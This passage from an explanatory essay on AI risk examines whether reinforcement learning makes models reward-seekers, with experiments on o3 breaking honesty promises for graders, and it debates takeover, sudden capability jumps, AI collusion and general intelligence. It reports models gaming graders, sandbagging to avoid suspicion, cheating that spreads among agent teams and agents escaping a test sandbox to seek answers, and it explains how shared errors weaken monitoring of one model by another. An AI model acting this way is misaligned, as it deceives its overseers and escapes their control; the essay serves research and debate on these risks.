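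They start with choices of programming style that hardly matter, such as whether to build a list with an explicit loop or with a more compact expression called a comprehension. They train two copies of a model, each on thousands of invented articles, memos and transcripts. In the first copy's documents, the grader rewards comprehensions and users prefer loops. The second copy's documents reverse these preferences. If the first copy then writes comprehensions 80% of the time and the second 30%, the 50-point difference measures how far the model follows the grader's preference over the users'.

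Telling the model what the grader wants would be easier, but the model might disbelieve it or suspect a test. The documents contrast the grader's preference with another party's because, in early trials, models that had learned only one party's preference tended to assume that other parties shared it. A model could therefore adopt the grader's style because it believed users would like it too. To check the method, the researchers trained three models to please a known party: the grader, users or OpenAI's leadership. On short programming tasks, the method identified the right party each time.

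They then applied it to versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of a reinforcement learning run that included no safety training. Across 14 coding evaluations, later versions sided more with the grader. The results changed comparatively little during training when the documents set users, OpenAI's leadership and European Union law against one another, so the model was not just becoming more responsive to everyone.

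A harder test involved honesty. The model had promised its supervisor to be honest, but could finish its task only by breaking the promise.

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewarded finishing | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewarded honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

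The late version usually kept its promises when it believed honesty would be rewarded. When it believed otherwise, it broke them, even though the documents said that OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty, and it sometimes acknowledged the conflict in its written reasoning. This behavior is a poor fit for Drexler's picture of systems that simply perform the assigned task. But the late version wasn't single-minded about finishing the task either, since it gave up on finishing when it thought the grader wanted something else.

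The researchers also compared OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b with a version trained to cheat. The original already shifted its behaviour towards the grader by 33 points on average, and the cheating version shifted by 86. Anthropic's models show signs of similar behaviour. Højmark and colleagues cite the company's report that Claude Mythos obtained the answers to a task without permission, then deliberately submitted a worse solution because a perfect score would look suspicious. A monitor of Claude Opus 4.8's internal activity found signs of attention to a grader in about 5% of sampled training episodes, even though the instructions had not mentioned grading and the model had written nothing about it.

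The evidence does not show that reinforcement learning makes every model a reward-seeker. The o3 versions were unfinished, the evaluations mostly concerned programming, and the trend was stronger in some evaluations than in others. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (2026), vigji repeated the experiment with Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning, and found no such effect. Olmo's training may have been too short or its tasks too different, but nobody has shown which. Højmark and colleagues themselves treat reward-seeking as something a model may do in some situations and not others. For example, a model might think about graders when it writes code but not when it chats.

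### Why varied training could make systems more alike

Training on more varied tasks probably helps stop a model from learning a narrow trick, but it could also strengthen any trick that works on all of them. The argument depends on how reinforcement learning spreads a strategy.

A model begins with several ways of approaching a task, each with some probability. It makes a number of attempts, and training raises the probability of those that scored better than average. Puria (2026), in *Puria's Shortform*, adds that training strengthens the motivation behind a successful attempt as well as the attempt itself, and that both carry over to other tasks to the extent that the tasks are similar. *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* (2026) derives an equation for the process which, without its terms for random noise, has this form:

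change in p ≈ η × p × f

Here p is the current probability of an attempt, η is the learning rate, and f is how strongly the scores favour attempts of that kind, including similar attempts at other tasks. Biologists use similar equations to model the spread of a gene or a species. A common attempt gains probability faster than a rare one with the same advantage.

Suppose a model has two ways to score well. One is a trick that works in a single environment, where it scores 0.9. The other is to work out what the grader checks and provide it, which scores 0.8 in any environment. Assume for simplicity that each round of training adds a strategy's score to its strength. After 1,000 rounds in one environment, the trick has a strength of 900 and the general strategy 800. If developers spread the same 1,000 rounds evenly over ten environments, each with its own trick, each trick gets 100 rounds and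 reaches 90, while the general strategy gets all 1,000 and still reaches 800. Even if only half the strength gained in one environment carries over to another, the general strategy has a strength of 80 + 360 = 440 in each, nearly five times that of the trick.

Højmark and colleagues expect continued reinforcement learning to make models rely more on tracking the grader, because that strategy scores well across many environments. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues at four organisations, offers a formal framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common, so that researchers can test such arguments quantitatively. If Højmark and colleagues are right, there is a reason to think advanced systems are one kind of agent that Omohundro did not have. Systems might converge because developers train them on ever more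 varied tasks with automatic graders, even if rationality does not require them to converge.

But doing what the user wants is also a strategy that works across environments. Suppose a model trains in 100 environments, and the graders in 5 of them reward the wrong thing. A model that does the intended task will pass in 95, while one that does whatever the grader rewards will pass in all 100, so training favours the second. If developers fix the 5 faulty graders, both models will pass in all 100 and training will favour neither. Varied training thus eliminates narrow tricks, but whether it favours satisfying the grader over doing the intended task depends on the faults in the graders.

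Better graders may therefore slow the growth of reward-seeking, but they won't necessarily remove it once it exists. Højmark and colleagues point out that a competent reward-seeker can score as well as a model with the intended aims, so training it on more tasks would not correct its aims.

Some forces also make systems less alike. In *Self-reward can elicit diverse model personas* (2026), Zhong trained a small Qwen model 60 times from the same starting point, on the same prompts in the same order, and let it choose its own reward from 0 to 9 after each answer. The resulting models differed widely. Some professed love for the universe, one type was a Party loyalist, and another had learned to declare that its own draft deserved full marks. Zhong calls this a toy project, and commercial developers don't let a model set its own reward like this. Still, it suggests that much of the pressure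 towards sameness comes from the grader rather than the design of the network. Vaid (2026) found in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* that agents working together copy cheating from each other, which adds to the pressure towards sameness.

### From seeking reward to seeking control

If training does produce reward-seekers, the classic conclusion may follow without any theorem about rational choice. Vigji cites the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra, who argued in 2022 that the easiest path to very powerful AI probably leads to an AI takeover unless developers take specific countermeasures. In her argument, developers reward a system on a wide range of tasks, and the system comes to aim at whatever earns a high score. As long as people control the scoring, the best way to score well is usually to do as they ask. A system that could seize control of the scoring could score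 higher by doing so, and would then have to stop people from taking it back.

One advantage of this argument over the older one is that it includes an account of what the system will want and how it comes to want it, so it doesn't rely on goals being a random draw from all possible goals. Another is that it explains why a dangerous system could look well behaved for years, much as Bostrom's pi-calculating machine would. Højmark and colleagues think that reward-seekers are most likely to go wrong where oversight is absent, flawed or powerless, and that in the extreme case a reward-seeker might try to seize control of the reward process.

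In July 2026, according to Faisal, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test called ExploitGym escaped the offline environment that was meant to contain them and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026) reports that they were looking for the answers to the test. The attack was a harmful means to a goal that sounds harmless, a high score on a test.

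Seeking reward is still far from trying to take over the world. A system that cares only about its score on the present task has a reason to steal the answers today, but no reason to spend a year gaining control of its developer. For that, it would also have to care about future scores, or about something else that a high score protects. Training on projects that last for months might produce such longer-range aims, though the experiments on o3 don't show that it does. Reward-seeking that appears only in programming tasks would be less dangerous still, but narrow habits can spread. Faisal mentions research that Anthropic published in August 2026, in which models that had learned to cheat during training went on to more serious misbehaviour.

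### Is there any evidence that would count against the case?

Mechanize, a company that builds training environments for AI, argues in an essay on *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that no observation could count against the book's thesis. Millions of people use AI every day, often in situations its training didn't cover, and they rarely if ever catch it plotting to kill anyone. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that developers trained the models to sound friendly, so their friendliness is little evidence of their goals. Mechanize replies that the same reasoning would let us suspect that a colleague who brings homemade cookies to the office has poisoned them. A colleague could have a motive to do that, but we need a specific reason to believe it.

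The essay also disputes the evidence in the book's online supplement, which includes examples of models blackmailing people, cheating at coding, flattering users and praising Hitler. The supplement presents these as signs of alien drives, but Mechanize considers the behavior very human.

S.K., a forum user who reposted the essay with replies, answers that no current model could survive without people or defeat them, so a model would gain nothing by trying. S.K. adds that some AI behaviour is alien, such as several chatbots' fascination with spirals, and that human drives offer little reassurance, since ordinary people have taken part in genocide. The reply about current models' weakness is reasonable, but it supports part of Mechanize's complaint. If both sides expect weak systems to behave well, we can't use that behaviour to decide which side is right.

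Mechanize argues instead that "you get what you train for". Evolution could shape human motives only through the genome, which contains nothing a person learns in life, whereas training adjusts every connection in a neural network. Mechanize thinks this makes training more like upbringing than like evolution. A child raised in a culture that condemns lending at interest will predictably condemn it too.

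This is a good objection to the analogy with evolution, but it doesn't rule out reward-seeking. Developers want helpful work, but they train models to get high scores. If models become what they are trained to be, a model trained with graders that can be fooled may learn to fool them. The results on o3 are not reassuring, and they fit Mechanize's theory about training at least as well as they fit the theory of alien drives.

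They also show that at least part of the case for danger can be tested. Reinforcement learning made o3 more inclined to side with its grader, but it might not have, and in Olmo it seems not to have done so. The claim about superintelligence is harder to test because, according to Yudkowsky and Soares, humanity gets only one attempt at aligning a system able to kill everyone. Mechanize answers that there will be many intermediate stages in which AI systems can resist control in some circumstances but not others, as Microsoft can now, giving people time to notice and correct problems. That depends on those systems revealing their aims before they can act on them freely, and some models already change their answers when they suspect they are being tested.

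## Whether many different systems are safer than one

The classic arguments usually allowed for almost none of the intermediate stages that Mechanize expects. In these arguments, an AI becomes good enough at AI research to improve itself. The improved version is even better at improving itself, and before long a single system can outthink all of humanity. Yudkowsky defended this picture, often called an intelligence explosion or "FOOM", in a 2008 debate with the economist Robin Hanson. Both expected AI to make growth much faster, but they disagreed about how sudden the change would be and whether it would start in one place.

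### A brain in a box

Ben Garfinkel, then a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, criticised this picture in an interview, *Ben Garfinkel on scrutinising classic AI risk arguments* (Lempel, Wiblin and Harris, 2020). He pointed out that it contains two jumps, one to human level and one from there to superintelligence. In the first, the world goes from having only narrow and fairly unimportant AI systems to having one about as capable as a person at nearly every mental task, within a month or even a day. Garfinkel called this the "brain in a box" scenario, borrowing the phrase from Yudkowsky. People had argued at length about the jump to superintelligence, but he could recall nothing in Bostrom's *Superintelligence* that defended the jump to human level.

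Garfinkel thought progress might look more like what he called smooth expansion. In this scenario, AI systems can do a few more human tasks each year, and individual systems gradually become more general, more independent and able to work for longer. By the time one system can do everything a person can, it may already be far better than people at most tasks, and many other powerful systems will exist alongside it. Narrow systems like Drexler's services might instead do most of the work. Garfinkel thought the most likely outcome was a mixture of systems, with different degrees of generality and agency, that would be hard to describe in advance.

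He put the probability of a jump like the one in the classic arguments below 10%, and admitted that the number was somewhat made up. But he gave at least a one in three chance that progress would eventually become radically faster, since research would no longer have to wait for human researchers. If that happened, he gave less than a 5% chance that the shift to the faster pace would take two years or less.

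People who expect a jump often point to evolution. Humans have been to the Moon, yet relatively few generations separate us from ancestors who could do little more than chimpanzees, which make crude tools. If AI development retraced that history in a hundred years, nothing remarkable might happen until the last year or even the last month. Others expect a single insight to unlock general intelligence, or expect AI to match people once developers have roughly as much computing power as a brain. Garfinkel gave these arguments little weight because nobody had worked them out in detail and because steady progress is common in technology. These are reasons to doubt the arguments, but they don't refute them. He acknowledged the complaint that he was undervaluing arguments merely because nobody had written them up.

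### What gradual progress would change

Gradual progress matters mainly because it lets people learn from failures they can survive. Climate change shows that seeing a problem coming doesn't guarantee that anyone will solve it, but Garfinkel thought we are much better off than if the climate had changed overnight. Deception should also show up early in clumsy forms. He mentioned a simulated robotic gripper that placed itself between an object and the camera, so it only appeared to be handling the object. Developers could test remedies on such systems, adjust those remedies as capabilities grow, and use AI tools to monitor other AI.

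Garfinkel also rejected the idea that developers will build a very intelligent system and then have to find the right goal for it before a deadline. Suppose they train a house-cleaning robot and reward it only for removing dust. It may throw out valuable things because they are dusty, or rip open the sofa cushions to get at the dust inside. Nobody would want such a robot, so its developers have to get better at conveying what people want before they have a product.

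This works less well for tasks whose results are hard to judge. Garfinkel conceded that a city-planning AI might look sensible while its plans went wrong in ways nobody noticed. Reward-seeking could stay hidden in the same way.

He accepts the orthogonality and instrumental convergence theses as usually stated, but thinks they fall far short of establishing a high risk. If an aeroplane has ten windows, each either open or closed, 1,023 of the 1,024 possible combinations leave at least one open. Nobody predicts from this that planes will fly with open windows, because engineers choose the design. For the same reason, we learn little from counting possible goals, as Thorstad also argues. The premise of a sudden, extreme and local leap is more doubtful. If progress turns out to be gradual and spread across many developers, that premise is false, and the argument would then have to be made without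 it.

### How lumpy innovation is

In *How Lumpy AI Services?*, Hanson writes that one small system is unlikely to suddenly get far ahead of the rest of the world, because innovation is rarely so "lumpy" that a single advance brings a large share of the total gain. If progress consists of thousands of small improvements by different companies, finding one of them gives a company only a small lead.

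Even if no single discovery is decisive, a few big systems might do everything because combining many tasks in one system is efficient. Hanson compares this worry to Marx and Engels's prediction that a monopolist would dominate each industry and that the monopolists would then merge. Larger firms do save on some costs, but firms often find it cheaper to buy things than to make them, and most scholars no longer expect unregulated firms to become huge. General models now perform many of the tasks AI is used for, but many companies make these models, so no single system does everything.

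The claim about innovation can be tested. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) reconstructs how better methods had cut the computation needed to train language models by 2023. It accounts for a 3,360-fold gain over the LSTM, an older network design. The switch from LSTMs to the transformer, the design behind today's language models, contributed a factor of 352, and a better balance between model size and the amount of training data contributed a factor of 3.7. Together these make about 1,300, which leaves a factor of 2.6 for everything else. On a logarithmic scale, the two innovations account for 88% of the gain.

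That is lumpier than Hanson's view suggests. But a big discovery puts one system ahead of everyone only if its owner can exploit it quickly and keep it secret. The transformer's benefit didn't arrive all at once. In the experiments, its advantage over the LSTM was about 8 times at a modest level of performance and 29 times at a better one, and the factor of 352 applies only to the much larger training runs of 2023. The exact figures are uncertain, because Gundlach and colleagues extrapolated them from small models. Google researchers also published the design in 2017, so their competitors could use it.

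### Whether the argument needs a leap

*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* says very little about a sudden leap. In *More Was Possible*, a review published in *Asterisk* in September 2025, Collier objects that the book's argument depends on one anyway. She thinks the claim that humanity gets only one attempt makes sense only if today's systems differ so much from the dangerous one that studying them teaches us nothing. She notes that Yudkowsky once expected AI to spend almost no time between the level of a village idiot and that of Einstein, but that it has spent plenty of time there. By the time of her review, 700 million people a week were using ChatGPT. Important and fairly general systems had therefore arrived before any AI could defeat humanity, much as Garfinkel expected.

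Harms, a researcher at MIRI, answers in *Contra Collier on IABIED* that the argument doesn't require a sudden leap or a single AI. The book's story deliberately features an AI that can't improve itself much until after it has disempowered humanity. He adds that continuous progress can be fast, and that even slow progress wouldn't give people a second try. If there were time for only one attempt to deflect an asteroid heading for Earth, experience with spacecraft would help, but failure would still kill everyone. He says that developers already see a steady trickle of warning signs and that most continue despite them.

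In an online reply, Collier withdrew her most extreme wording about an intelligence explosion, but maintained that the book's argument needs some radical break between the dangerous system and its predecessors. She argues that no particular level of intelligence makes a system able to take over the world, because success would also depend on how people and their other AI systems responded, and on slow work such as biological experiments. She concludes only that the book hasn't ruled out the possibility that we will be fine.

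Harms is right that gradual progress doesn't make the last step safe. But if many systems of similar strength exist by then, a rebellious one would have to get past the others. Whether the others would resist it or join it is a separate question.

### Ten systems with a one in ten chance

Suppose ten AI systems run important parts of the economy, and each has a 10% chance of being willing to join a scheme to take power from humans. If these chances are independent, the probability that all ten would join is 0.1^10, or one in ten billion. If the systems share a flaw, so that either all of them would join or none would, the probability is 10%.

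| Willing systems that a takeover requires | Probability if independent | Probability if all share one flaw |
|---|---|---|
| At least one | 65% | 10% |
| At least six | 0.015% | 10% |
| All ten | 0.00000001% | 10% |

If a single misaligned system could cause a catastrophe, variety increases the risk, because each different system is another chance for something to go wrong. Variety helps only if aligned systems can stop misaligned ones. That is much less likely if one system is far ahead, so the argument about sudden leaps in capability still matters.

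Real systems will fall somewhere between these extremes. For two systems that fail with probabilities p₁ and p₂, Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, write the probability that both fail as

p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

Here ρ is the correlation between their failures, which is 0 if the failures are independent. If each system fails 10% of the time, the chance that both fail is 0.01 + 0.09ρ. A correlation of 0.3 raises that chance from 1% to 3.7%.

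Gorbett and colleagues had pairs of open models judge the same claims, and used the models' internal activity to tell which claims they accepted. Errors were less correlated in mixed pairs, whose models came from different families, than in same-family pairs (0.26 compared with 0.36). But both models in mixed pairs still accepted 8.9% of the false claims, compared with 9.8% for same-family pairs. With another method of reading the internal activity, mixed pairs did slightly worse than same-family pairs.

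### Shared mistakes

Models from different companies make many of the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared answers to multiple-choice questions from over 350 models in all. On a leaderboard with 71 models, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average. Random choices among the three wrong answers would have matched 33% of the time. More accurate models had more similar errors, even when they had different designs and came from different companies, so errors may become more alike as models improve.

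Forecasts show a similar pattern. According to *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with the usual 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters. Surprising events can cause shared errors among human forecasters as well as among models.

A panel of models is therefore worth much less than its size suggests. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families to judge how one sentence bears on another, for example whether it contradicts it. The average correlation between their errors was 0.39. A standard formula gives the number of independent votes that would be as informative:

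9 / (1 + 8 × 0.39) ≈ 2.2

All nine models were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, whereas fewer than one such item would be expected if their errors were independent. A model was counted as wrong when it disagreed with most of the 100 people who judged the same item, so some of these errors may be reasonable differences over unclear sentences.

Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, avoids this difficulty by using mathematics problems with definite answers. All 67 models, from 21 providers, failed the same 17 of 330 problems, or 5.2%. A calculation from the correlations between pairs of models had predicted only 2.3%. Seventeen problems are too few to measure the gap precisely, but Chen also proves that correlations between pairs aren't enough to determine how often a whole group fails together.

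For example, suppose two coin tosses determine which of three systems fail. System A fails if the first coin lands heads, and system B fails if the second one does. If system C fails when the coins match, all three fail together a quarter of the time. If C instead fails when the coins differ, the three never all fail together. In both cases, any two of the systems fail independently. Testing AI systems two at a time could therefore miss a flaw that matters only when all of them have it.

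The evidence about open-ended answers is weaker. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) reports that different models often give strikingly similar responses even to questions with no right answer. In its best-known example, 25 models each wrote 50 metaphors about time, which supposedly fell into two main groups, time as a river and time as a weaver. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) repeated the exercise with 15 newer models and found the river in about 80% of the responses, the weaver in only 14%, and many rarer images.

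They also question how *Artificial Hivemind* measures similarity. Between 20% and 32% of answer pairs that expressed different ideas still passed its similarity threshold, just because both answers responded to the same request. The original pairs passed two to three times as often, so some of the similarity is real. But without comparable answers from people, we can't tell whether the models are unusually alike.

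None of these studies measured whether models would join a scheme against humans. Models that make the same mistakes could still differ completely in honesty, and the large differences in cheating rates between models suggest that their dispositions do vary. But shared mistakes weaken an important safeguard, using one model to check another, because the checker won't flag an error it would make itself, even if it is loyal to humans.

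### How a cheat spreads

Systems can also lose their independence after developers release them, by learning from each other. Vaid tested this with programming problems in which one of the visible tests was wrong, so correct code always failed it. The instructions told agents not to get around the tests. An honest agent could submit correct code and fail, or stop and report the fault. Agents could also cheat, for example by writing code that returned whatever answer the faulty test expected. In the team experiments, agents could open a record of code their teammates had submitted, usually with a label showing whether an automatic check had accepted it.

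Only 7% of agents cheated when they worked alone. In teams, 94% of those that saw a teammate's accepted cheat also cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. Rejecting cheats didn't fully stop them from spreading. An AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, yet 59 of the 172 agents that then saw the code cheated too. They may have learned from the code how to pass the test, even though the code was labeled as an example not to follow.

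Vaid then built 12 networks of 256 agents, in which each agent saw the work of six neighbours. Every network contained one planted agent that always cheated and 64 that were always honest. On one problem, cheating among the other agents rose from 11% to 30% in three rounds. Agents with a cheating neighbour cheated 44% of the time, compared with 2% for the rest. When the honest agents posted warnings, only 12% of the others were cheating after three rounds. On a different problem, no agent copied the planted cheat, so the spread depends heavily on the task.

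All the agents under test in these networks were GPT-5.6 Luna, so the results show how quickly a flaw can spread among copies of one model, but not what would happen in a mixed population. Other OpenAI models and two open models also copied accepted cheats, but Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 trials where it could see an accepted cheat. A mixed team might therefore include agents that report such faults.

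The timing of a warning would matter, though. After an honest agent's warning, 20% of agents cheated if the earlier cheat was unlabelled, but 82% did if the system had already accepted it. We also can't assume that Claude models always resist, because Vaid cites another experiment in which an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5 did. Outside the laboratory, the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* describes a swarm of agents in which bad behaviour seems to have spread, with no evidence that any agent tried to report or stop it.

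### Bargains that leave people out

Variety might not protect people even if AI systems had quite different goals and never copied each other, because they could still make deals with one another. Yudkowsky and Soares's book mentions the possibility of thousands of superhuman AIs, all waiting for a day when a change of strategy would succeed militarily. Harms quotes this passage to show that the argument doesn't depend on one dominant AI. He also quotes the book's online supplement, which says it is hard to predict whether one AI will dominate or several of similar ability will form their own civilisation, perhaps with property rights.

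Critics answer that law and trade would bind the AIs as well. *Taxonomy of AI-risk counterarguments*, an online list of reasons not to worry, includes a version of this answer in which many AIs appear within a short time and have no special ability to coordinate. Each respects existing rights and property to preserve the precedent that protects its own, and together they stop any one of them from taking over.

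This answer depends on how much the AIs distrust each other. Suppose ten AIs own 5 units of wealth each and people own 50. If the AIs seize everything people own and share it equally, each will have 10, but each then risks losing everything to the others. If the chance of that is q, an AI that joins can expect to have 10 × (1 − q), which is more than 5 only if q is below 50%. AIs that deeply distrust each other would therefore leave people's property alone, even if they cared nothing about people.

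However, the AIs might find ways to trust each other. Bostrom pointed out that an agent might change its own goals to make a promise believable, which humans can't do. The AIs could also agree on a rule that protects only AIs. European governments made a similar agreement in 1884 and 1885, when they met in Berlin to set rules for claiming territory in Africa and invited no African rulers.

Hanson's comparison with companies is more encouraging, since competition usually makes a monopoly hard to keep. He suggests weakening the incentives that lead technology firms to grow large, such as patent pools and the fixed costs of complying with regulation. But firms that collude still need human workers, customers and courts. AIs that needed none of these would have less reason to include people in their agreements, unless people could punish them for breaking the law.

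## Whether all the sciences draw on one general ability

AI systems could make bargains that excluded people only if they were good at much more than their assigned jobs. An AI that did excellent chemistry and understood nothing else wouldn't know there was a bargain to make. A laboratory that needs only chemistry might hope to buy such a system. Proponents of the classic arguments doubt that it could, because they think a machine with enough general ability for chemistry would also have enough to break into computers.

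### Astrophysics without evolution's help

Bensinger gives the best version of this argument in MIRI's *The basic reasons I expect AGI ruin* (April 2023). He uses "general intelligence" to mean whatever lets human brains do astrophysics and category theory, a very abstract branch of mathematics, even though they didn't evolve to do either. He stresses that humans gained all the sciences at once.

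Bensinger contrasts this with AlphaGo, the program that beat the best human Go players. AlphaGo only considers sequences of board positions. The physical world is too complicated to simulate in full, so a scientist has to choose which details matter. An engineer designing a bridge can ignore individual atoms, but a chemist often can't. He thinks the problems are so varied that the rules for making this choice have to be very general.

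He names two tasks that he expects people to automate only once they have STEM-level AGI, if ever: performing open-heart surgery reliably in an ordinary, messy operating room, and matching smart humans across all the work in one hard science. He suspects that a narrow system could do either in principle, but strongly expects developers to find general reasoners first, as evolution did. His claim is about what developers will find first, so the mere possibility of a narrow system that can do science doesn't refute it.

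One weakness is that our list of sciences includes only those that people can do. If human brains can't do some science, nobody has founded it. We should therefore expect humans to manage all the sciences they know of, whether their ability is fully general or just broad. Still, the length of the list is striking.

### Red cars and blue cars

Yudkowsky defended the same view in a written debate with Richard Ngo in 2021. He said it is very hard to build a system that can drive red cars but isn't close to being able to drive blue ones. He argued that developers who train it only on red cars will get the other ability whether they want it or not. They might teach it to refuse to drive blue cars, but it would still have nearly everything it needed to drive them.

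His other example came from his earlier debate with Hanson, who had expected AI to need separate training in many domains. Yudkowsky had pointed out that humans can design cars even though they have a visual cortex but no "Car Design Cortex". By 2021 he thought the language model GPT-3 had shown more generality, with a simpler design, than even he had argued for.

He was right that Hanson had underestimated general models. But a car's colour makes no difference to how it drives, and chemistry and computer intrusion may not be that similar. They might differ as much as driving a car and sailing a ship. The brain's lack of a Car Design Cortex is better evidence, because hunting and car design look like very different tasks. It shows that a brain adapted to hunting can learn to design cars, given years of teaching, but not that every system able to design cars could learn to hunt.

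Yudkowsky admits that he has had little success explaining what these tasks have in common. He told Ngo that people who don't understand this will systematically think abilities are more separate than they are. Ngo replied that ignorance can also cause the opposite mistake, since we tend to lump abilities together when we don't know the mechanisms behind them. Yudkowsky agreed, and said that someone who knew nothing about eyes, ears or the brain areas that serve them would be more likely to assume that anything that can see can also hear.

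### What chimpanzees lack

Ngo noted that people once considered chess the pinnacle of reasoning, but the algorithm that mastered it is useless for almost anything else. Systems that beat people at Go and the video games StarCraft and Dota, or that predicted how proteins fold, were also far from general. Ngo expected this pattern to continue until AI was superhuman at proving theorems, programming and many types of scientific research.

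Yudkowsky answered that these tasks are not all alike. He found it easy to believe that AI could prove a famous mathematical conjecture without being able to destroy the world. He said that designing microscopic machines was a different order of problem, partly because it involves forming hypotheses about the physical world. This is a substantial concession, because category theory is one of Bensinger's two examples of what general intelligence makes possible, and Yudkowsky allowed that a fairly shallow system might become superhuman at formal proof.

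Ngo and Yudkowsky also disagreed about how generality arises. Ngo saw a continuous spectrum between memorising patterns and general intelligence. He argued that to memorise more patterns, a system has to find what they have in common and use some to infer others. If the patterns come from the real world, he thought, the system gradually builds a model of that world. Yudkowsky accepted this but doubted that systems like GPT-3 could continue along the spectrum until they generalised as deeply as humans do from as few examples.

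Ngo took Yudkowsky to believe that a system needs a sharp change in its algorithms before it can reason reliably about open scientific problems, and that humans underwent such a change after their ancestors split from those of chimpanzees. Ngo thinks this is unlikely, because the two species have very similar brains and split recently in evolutionary terms. He attributes the gap in ability between them to humans' bigger brains, small adaptations of motivation and attention that make human infants focus on language and mimicry, and the rich culture in which humans grow up.

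If that is right, chimpanzees are fairly general learners whose intelligence isn't aimed at learning what humans learn. Ngo predicts that chimpanzees with a human-like drive to learn from others, raised in an equally rich culture, could do manual jobs and perhaps operate machinery. The evidence is limited, because people have raised chimpanzees in human families only a handful of times, and Ngo suspects that reports are biased towards success. AI systems, by contrast, learn from human culture from the start, so he doesn't expect later ones to make a sudden leap by gaining access to it.

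Carl Shulman, who commented on the debate, suggested another way for small differences to have large effects. A reasoner that makes a mistake in 1% of its steps will complete a 100-step argument without a mistake about 37% of the time. If it cuts its error rate to 0.1%, it will succeed about 90% of the time. This supports Ngo's view that no new algorithm is needed to explain the gap between chimpanzees and humans. But it also means that a modest improvement in an AI could quickly let it do much harder work.

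Yudkowsky replied that he has a more detailed account of what systems like GPT-3 lack, but that publishing a correct list would help people build AGI. That may be a good reason to withhold it, but it means others can't compare his explanation with Ngo's.

### Chimpanzee scientists and Einstein

Ngo then imagined a species with no more general intelligence than chimpanzees, but as well adapted to abstract reasoning and technology as chimpanzees are to physical survival. Just as chimpanzees can learn to find their way around an unfamiliar forest, this species could learn to find its way around an unfamiliar area of science. Ngo claimed that it would be better at research than humans. If so, an AI could surpass human scientists without having as much general intelligence as they do. He acknowledged that the case is strange and may not add much to our intuitions about AI.

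Yudkowsky came closest to answering this when he replied to a related argument from Ngo. Ngo had said that evolution optimised human brains very little for science, so an AI as good as Einstein at science should be much easier to build than one equally good at taking over the world. Yudkowsky broadly agreed, but said that until Ngo understood what the two tasks had in common, he would overestimate how much easier the scientific AI was to build and how far AI could get with science alone.

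Bensinger uses the same fact about evolution to argue that AI is dangerous. Humans can barely multiply smallish numbers in their heads, while a machine could in principle hold thousands of mathematical structures in working memory. He therefore expects AI to surpass human scientists almost as soon as it equals them, as happened in Go. Ngo and Bensinger could both be right. If humans are poor at science, a machine built for science should beat them, but that machine could be either narrow or general.

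Ngo's last point concerns where narrow AI would reach its limit. Yudkowsky usually treats the distance between a village idiot and Einstein as tiny compared with the range of possible minds. In this debate, however, he thought an AI with a village idiot's intelligence, trained only on subjects like mathematics, would probably not destroy the world, but he was more worried about one at Einstein's level. Ngo asked why the gap should matter so much here. If narrow systems can outperform a whole society of weak human reasoners at science, he argued, it would be odd for their limit to fall just short of Einstein.

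Yudkowsky called this one of the very rare cases where the gap makes a structural difference, but he didn't say what the difference was. Shulman's arithmetic suggests one possibility, that if original theories take long chains of reasoning, a small difference in reliability could separate Einstein from almost everyone else. That would explain why the threshold falls where it does, but a narrow system might also reach the required reliability.

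### Which human, and who runs the laboratory?

An online commenter objected to Bensinger's term "STEM-level AGI" because STEM is a domain and not a level. The term could mean the level of a high-school student, of someone with a doctorate, or of all humanity working a hundred times faster. Bensinger answered that he meant an AI at least as productive as a scientist who makes a variety of original contributions to a hard science. It would design experiments and operate equipment, but it wouldn't have to be good enough to win a Nobel Prize.

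Most people would fail that test. *If your AGI definition excludes most humans it sucks* objects to this sort of standard, though it is about definitions of AGI in general. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) sets a much lower bar, the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. Todd, in *Do we already have AGI?*, describes a scale on which "expert AGI" performs at the 90th percentile and superintelligent AI outperforms all humans. A percentile means little unless we know who is being compared. If only one adult in a hundred can do chemistry research, a person at the 90th percentile of all adults can't.

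Todd's scale counts only non-physical tasks, and it is unclear whether Bensinger's standard for STEM-level AGI should do the same. His main definition requires only mental machinery, so an AI with no hands could meet it. *An artificially structured argument for expecting AGI ruin* even allows a STEM-level AGI to be bad at physics because it isn't familiar with the field. Bensinger also offers an alternative definition, under which an AI must match smart humans across all the scientific work in one hard science. That work includes running a laboratory, so an AI might meet this definition years after it meets the main one.

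Those years matter because Bensinger's five-year forecast of ruin starts with the invention of STEM-level AGI. He dates the invention to when a developer correctly recognises that it can build such a system within a year. People who define STEM-level AGI differently could disagree for years about whether the forecast period has started.

A more serious problem is that his two definitions cover the same systems only if the classic claim is true. An AI that could do all the work of a materials scientist but could never learn biology would meet the definition about one science but not the one about all of them. Bensinger can reply that nobody will build such an AI before a general one, but that is the claim he needs to establish.

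### One number for every model

In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman noticed that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others. He proposed that a single general ability, which he called g, explained this. Researchers now look for something similar in AI by treating models as the test-takers and benchmarks as the tests.

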